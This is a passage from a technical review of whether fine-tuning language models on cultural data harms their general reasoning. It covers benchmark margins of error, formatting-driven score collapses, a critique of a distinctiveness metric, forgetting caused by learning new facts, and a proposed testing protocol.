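| Llama 3.1 | HellaSwag | 71.5 | 72.7 | +1.2 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | 36.8 | 38.7 | +1.9 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | CommonsenseQA | 80.3 | 80.6 | +0.3 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | HellaSwag | 75.9 | 77.5 | +1.6 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | MMLU-Pro | 47.0 | 47.1 | +0.1 | 1.3 |

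Like the margins for the cultural tests, these are somewhat too wide. If the trained and untrained models differed on a quarter of the questions, with one right and the other wrong, the margins would be about 2.8, 1.0 and 0.9 points for the three tests. Llama's gain on MMLU-Pro and Qwen's on HellaSwag exceed both the wider and the narrower margins. Llama's other two gains are borderline, and Qwen's other two are too small to distinguish from chance.

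Zeng and colleagues tested C-Mining on Global-MMLU-Lite, which has 400 questions in each of more than a dozen languages. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 54.28 to 54.56 percent and Qwen3-32B's from 69.27 to 69.61. These gains of 0.28 and 0.34 points are too small to distinguish from no change, because the margin of error would be more than 1.5 points even if every translation counted as a new question. Half of the questions depend on cultural knowledge, so a gain on those could hide a loss on the rest.

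For CARE, Guo and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3.1-8B on native speakers' ratings, with separate versions for Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. The model scored 69.1 on the English MMLU before training, and the three versions scored 69.1, 69.1 and 69.0. On exams in each version's own language, scores changed by +0.1, −0.3 and +1.4 points. The largest change was on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The Chinese version raised that score from 37.8 to 40.8, but the test has only 817 questions, so the gain could be chance.

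This is good evidence that a light round of DPO does little harm. But the researchers didn't run these tests on the models they trained with SFT, which were the most likely to have lost some reasoning ability, since some of them had become much worse at answering cultural questions.

Li and colleagues tested CultureLLM on BIG-Bench Hard, which contains difficult reasoning tasks, and GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. They report that it mostly did as well as GPT-3.5 did without the culture training.

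### Whether reasoning improved

Feng and colleagues conclude that CulFiT improves general reasoning. Their scores support a weaker claim, that it did no measurable harm on these three tests. Qwen's MMLU-Pro score changed by +0.1 points with a margin of error of 1.3, so a true loss of more than about 1.2 points is unlikely. CommonsenseQA is a smaller test, so Qwen's result there is still consistent with a true loss of almost 3 points.

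The gains that exceed the margin may not come from better reasoning. CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag mostly test knowledge of everyday life, which is close to what CulFiT teaches. MMLU-Pro includes a lot of calculation, but also history, law and psychology. If Llama's 1.9-point gain came from those subjects, the model learned facts or got better at choosing between options. Reporting the scores by subject would show where the gain came from without further testing.

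As with the cultural tests, the gains could come from training in general. On the 150 MMLU questions used to test the translations, the English scores hardly changed.

### An exam score that fell by more than half

Adilazuarda and colleagues tested each of their ten cultural adapters on MMLU. The training data came from three sources: answers to the World Values Survey, a Wikipedia article about each culture, and NormAd, a collection of social norms with short stories about people who follow or break them. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the ten adapters, as percentages. On a four-option exam like MMLU, F1 is usually close to the percentage of correct answers.

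| Training data | Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.38 | not reported | not reported |
| Surveys | 42.78 | 45.31 | 68.32 |
| Wikipedia | 26.33 | 8.23 | 58.32 |
| Norm stories | 19.63 | 8.07 | 65.57 |
| Surveys and Wikipedia | 49.02 | 47.05 | 68.22 |
| Surveys and norm stories | 50.43 | 55.19 | 67.51 |
| All three | 52.61 | 64.94 | 67.33 |

Llama lost 26 points after training on norm stories alone, but gained 5 when the training also included survey answers. Adding survey answers raised Gemma's score from 8 to 55. Survey answers about religion and family contain no chemistry or mathematics, so they can't have restored knowledge that the norm stories had erased. The models probably kept the knowledge throughout but stopped expressing it in a form the test could score.

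The researchers also suspect that the models became worse at following instructions, and their count of invalid replies supports this. After training on norm stories alone, 72.3 percent of Llama's replies, 82.7 percent of Gemma's and 10.1 percent of Qwen's contained no recognisable answer. When the training data also included survey data, there were no invalid replies.

The format of the training data offers a simple explanation. The scoring program reads up to 25 new tokens and searches for a heading with the word "Answer", followed by a letter from A to D. The survey examples use the same heading before each answer, but the Wikipedia and NormAd examples don't. Training on surveys therefore gave the models practice in the format the program searches for.

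When the program finds no answer, it records "A". A model that always answered "A" would be right about 25 percent of the time, but its F1 score, averaged over the four letters, would be only about 10. So we can learn almost nothing about Gemma's knowledge from its scores of about 8.

The training was also very short. NormAd supplied an average of 113 examples per culture, and six passes over them in batches of 32 come to about 21 weight updates. That is enough to change how a model formats its answers, but it seems too little to remove much of its knowledge of biology.

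Even the untrained Llama's score of 45.38 looks too low, since Guo and colleagues measured 69.1 percent for the same model on the English MMLU. The best score in the table, 52.61, is still 16 points below that. The test therefore probably understated the model's ability, and the apparent gain from combining all three sources probably recovered only part of the difference.

Formatting doesn't explain every loss, because Llama gave no invalid replies after training on surveys alone but still lost 2.6 points. This change is an improvement in the paper's text but a loss in its table. The ten adapters' scores ranged from 40.11 for Portuguese to 46.05 for Greek. For the version of Llama without instruction training, they ranged from 19.74 for Turkish to 48.67 for Bengali. All ten adapters learned from the same survey questions, with different answers for each culture, and there is no obvious reason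 why Bengali answers would help with chemistry. The range suggests that the training, the test or both were unstable.

Qwen held up best, but without its score before this training, we can't tell whether it lost any general reasoning ability. It scored 10 points lower after training on Wikipedia alone than after training on surveys.

A model that can no longer follow a format is still worse, whether or not it can produce the correct answer. For example, it might respond with a story about table manners when a user asks for a single letter.

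### The distinctiveness score

Adilazuarda and colleagues also wanted to know whether each adapter worked best on its own culture. Their measure, C-DIST, uses tests in which the model must spot offensive posts, spam and similar texts. Let $M_{i,j}$ be the F1 score of the adapter for culture $i$ on the test for culture $j$. Then, for $n$ cultures,

$$\text{C-DIST} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{i,i}}{\max_j M_{j,i}}.$$

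If the Korean adapter scores 36 on the Korean test and the best of the ten adapters scores 40, Korea contributes 0.9. A result of 1 means no adapter outscores the matching one on any test.

| Training data | Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Wikipedia | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Norm stories | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Surveys and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
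| Surveys and norm stories | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

The researchers conclude that adding norm stories to survey data makes the adapters more distinct. They also see a trade-off, because combining all three sources gave Llama and Gemma their best MMLU scores but poor C-DIST scores.

C-DIST doesn't measure distinctiveness, because ten identical adapters would tie on every test and get a perfect score of 1. In the detailed Llama results, with survey data alone, the matching adapter came first on two of the ten tests, and the Spanish adapter came first on eight. Adding norm stories raised C-DIST from 0.76 to 0.89 because the adapters' results moved closer together, but the matching adapter then came first on only one test.

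A better measure would subtract the other nine adapters' average score from the matching adapter's score. Identical adapters would score 0, and an adapter that was good at everything would not raise the overall result, because its high scores would also be subtracted from the other adapters' scores on their own tests.

### How hard each method trains

CulFiT's good results could be due to gentle training. The table compares the settings.

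| Training | Learning rate | Passes over the data | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adilazuarda and colleagues, SFT | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 | LoRA, rank 64 |
| CulFiT, SFT | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.35 or 2.8 | LoRA, rank 16 |
| CulFiT, DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.98 or 7.8 | LoRA, rank 16 |
| C-Mining, SFT | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | not reported | LoRA |
| CARE, DPO | 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | All |

CulFiT has two figures for passes because its batch size is ambiguous. CARE's learning rate isn't directly comparable with the others, since adapters usually need higher rates than full training.

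The learning rate probably doesn't explain the collapse after training on norm stories, although Adilazuarda and colleagues used one 20 times that of CulFiT's SFT stage, and a higher rate makes forgetting more likely. With the usual optimisers, one update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so their 21 updates could move it by about 0.004, compared with about 0.01 for CulFiT's 1,000 SFT updates. This comparison is crude because updates often cancel out, but it suggests that the content and format of the examples mattered more than the learning rate.

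### Why learning new facts can damage old ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of learning a task from that of learning new facts. They asked a model each question 20 times with different examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model was consistently right and as unknown if it was never right. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, such as the capitals of states, and tested it on known facts that were not in the training data.

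In the first one or two passes, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93 percent. That accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. It did not fall this way when the researchers trained the model only on known facts. Larger models, including Llama 3.1-8B, showed the same pattern. The drop therefore came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

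The researchers then invented places to find out which new facts do the most damage. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes. After the model learned the countries of a million places with realistic names, its accuracy on real places was 39 points below its peak. With random codes, the drop was never more than 4 points. With 10,000 places, the drop grew from 2.1 to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the names became more realistic.

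Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory that links an internal representation of each subject, its key $k$, to an output direction $u$ for each answer. One training step on a new fact with answer $a$ changes the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject by

$$\Delta s_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\bar{u}$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. Suppose the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece. Because the keys for Bergadena and Milan overlap, the score of "Greece" rises for Milan too. If it overtakes "Italy", the model has forgotten where Milan is.

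Adding up many new facts gives an approximate chance of forgetting an old one:

$$\Pr(\text{forget}) \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right).$$

Here $m$ is the right answer's lead over its closest rival, $S$ is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old key and each new key, $d$ is the number of dimensions of a key, and $g$ is a decreasing function. By this formula, doubling the learning rate does as much damage as learning four times as many equally similar facts. The derivation makes several simplifying assumptions, and the researchers use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much forgetting occurs.

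If this explanation is right, training on cultural facts is especially likely to cause forgetting, because a new fact about weddings in Malaysia resembles much of what a model already knows about weddings in Indonesia. The model would first forget facts about neighbouring cultures, which a test of algebra or biology would not detect. This could be one reason why some culture training lowers scores on cultural tests.

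The experiment also suggests why CulFiT did no visible harm. The losses grew after the first one or two passes over the training data, and CulFiT's SFT stage made at most about three. But stopping early may also have kept the model from learning many of the new facts.

Which weights the training changes also makes a large difference. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Held-out known facts answered correctly |
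|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, but without any new facts | – | 95.8% |

Attention layers move information between the tokens of a text, and feed-forward layers process each token separately. When trained only in its attention layers, the model learned the task but almost none of the new facts, and it forgot very little. Adilazuarda and colleagues' adapters changed only attention weights, which is another reason to think their low MMLU scores came from formatting. It also raises the question of whether such adapters can learn many cultural facts.

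### What broader tests find

The CulFiT, C-Mining and CARE papers test general ability mostly with multiple-choice questions. They don't report whether the trained models can still write out a solution to a mathematics problem, produce working code, give a long, well-organised answer, or refuse a harmful request. MMLU-Pro contains mathematics questions, but Feng and colleagues report no separate score for them. Mathematics deserves a separate check because Sahu and colleagues found that mathematics scores fell by 5 points after training on culture-related data.

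Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, cover much more. They combine 28 existing benchmarks into a test suite with three parts:

- **What the model can do:** knowledge, mathematics, code, reasoning, use of a given text, and whether these abilities survive rewording or a change of language.
- **What it does by default:** whether it answers or refuses, how much it covers, and how long and heavily formatted its answers are.
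- **How well it carries out instructions:** required formats, use of software tools, long conversations, long documents and citations.

They trained seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on legal and medical data. Results are percentage changes from the original model's score. After legal training, one Qwen model with 80 billion parameters gained 0.4 percent on MMLU-Pro but lost 16.4 percent on the multilingual tests. Testing only on MMLU-Pro would have missed the loss.

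Under matched conditions, SFT lowered scores by an average of 12.7 percent, while DPO lowered them by 2.7 percent. After SFT on legal data, Llama's answers were 35.8 percent shorter and Gemma's were 39.3 percent shorter. Gemma also became 54.9 percent less likely to attempt tasks with missing information, which isn't always bad, since asking for the missing information may be the right response. Most of the losses in knowledge and skills were in mathematics and code.

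As a side effect, DPO made Llama about 7 percent less likely to refuse unsafe requests. But when DPO followed SFT, it partly reversed the losses from SFT. CulFiT also applies DPO after SFT, so its DPO stage may have repaired some of that damage. Testing the model after each stage would show whether it did.

These results come from law and medicine, and culture training could have different effects. For example, CulFiT trains in many languages, which might protect multilingual skills. But its SFT stage teaches the model to reproduce reference answers of a particular length and style, so the length and form of its answers will probably change.

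### Remedies

Adding survey answers to norm stories kept Llama's and Gemma's MMLU scores from collapsing. The benefit probably came from the question-and-answer format, so an easier fix would be to put all the training material into several common formats, including short answers and multiple choice.

Thede and colleagues found that the usual way to preserve general skills, mixing ordinary instructions, mathematics and code into the training data, is unreliable. Both replacing legal data with general data and removing the general examples from their legal mixture reduced some losses of ability and increased others. It makes more sense to replay examples of the specific skills that a test shows are declining.

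A lower learning rate should reduce forgetting, according to the formula above, but it also slows learning. Similarly, when Thede and colleagues used smaller LoRA adapters or merged the trained weights with the original ones, forgetting decreased but the models also improved less on legal tasks.

**Staying close to the original answers.** Kaplan and colleagues got the best results with self-distillation. They first trained the model for one pass on facts it already knew, then froze a copy of it. In the rest of the training, they penalised the model for moving away from the copy's output probabilities:

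$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\text{KL}\!\left(\pi_{\text{frozen}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' token probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model learned almost as many new facts as with ordinary training, but accuracy on the held-out facts fell by only 2 points from its peak instead of 15. LoRA and three other ways of restricting the weights had final accuracies between 78 and 84 percent, compared with 91 percent for self-distillation.

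Self-distillation also worked with Alpaca's general instructions. Accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary training and 1.7 points with self-distillation, which did not reduce the quality of the answers. Using self-distillation in CulFiT would require only a frozen copy of the model and some extra computing, which makes it the most promising remedy to try.

Training only the attention layers suits projects meant to change how a model uses its knowledge, for example by getting it to apply norms it has already learned. It is a poor choice for teaching new facts.

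### A test protocol

1. **Set the largest acceptable loss before training.** With a limit of 2 points, the model passes a test only if the whole 95 percent interval for the change lies above −2. If the two models differ in correctness on a tenth of the questions, about 960 questions give a margin of 2 points. If they differ on a quarter, it takes about 2,400.
2. **Choose tests with different kinds of output.** Use MMLU-Pro with scores by subject, mathematics problems with written solutions, programming tasks that a computer can check, instructions with precise format rules, and long questions in several languages. For refusals, include harmless requests that sound dangerous as well as harmful ones.
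3. **Count invalid replies separately.** Report the score with invalid replies marked wrong and again with them left out. Repeat the test with a second prompt format. If the loss disappears, it was mainly a matter of form.
4. **Test neighbouring facts.** Before training, find a few hundred cultural facts that the model reliably gets right and keep them out of the training data. Include facts about countries close to those in the data, and ask the same questions again afterwards.
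5. **Test at several points.** Run a small version of the tests after each pass, after SFT and after DPO. The best stopping point may come before the cultural score reaches its peak.
6. **Compare answers, not just scores.** Record the average length of answers and how much it varies. Have readers compare 100 long answers from before and after training on subjects that have nothing to do with culture.
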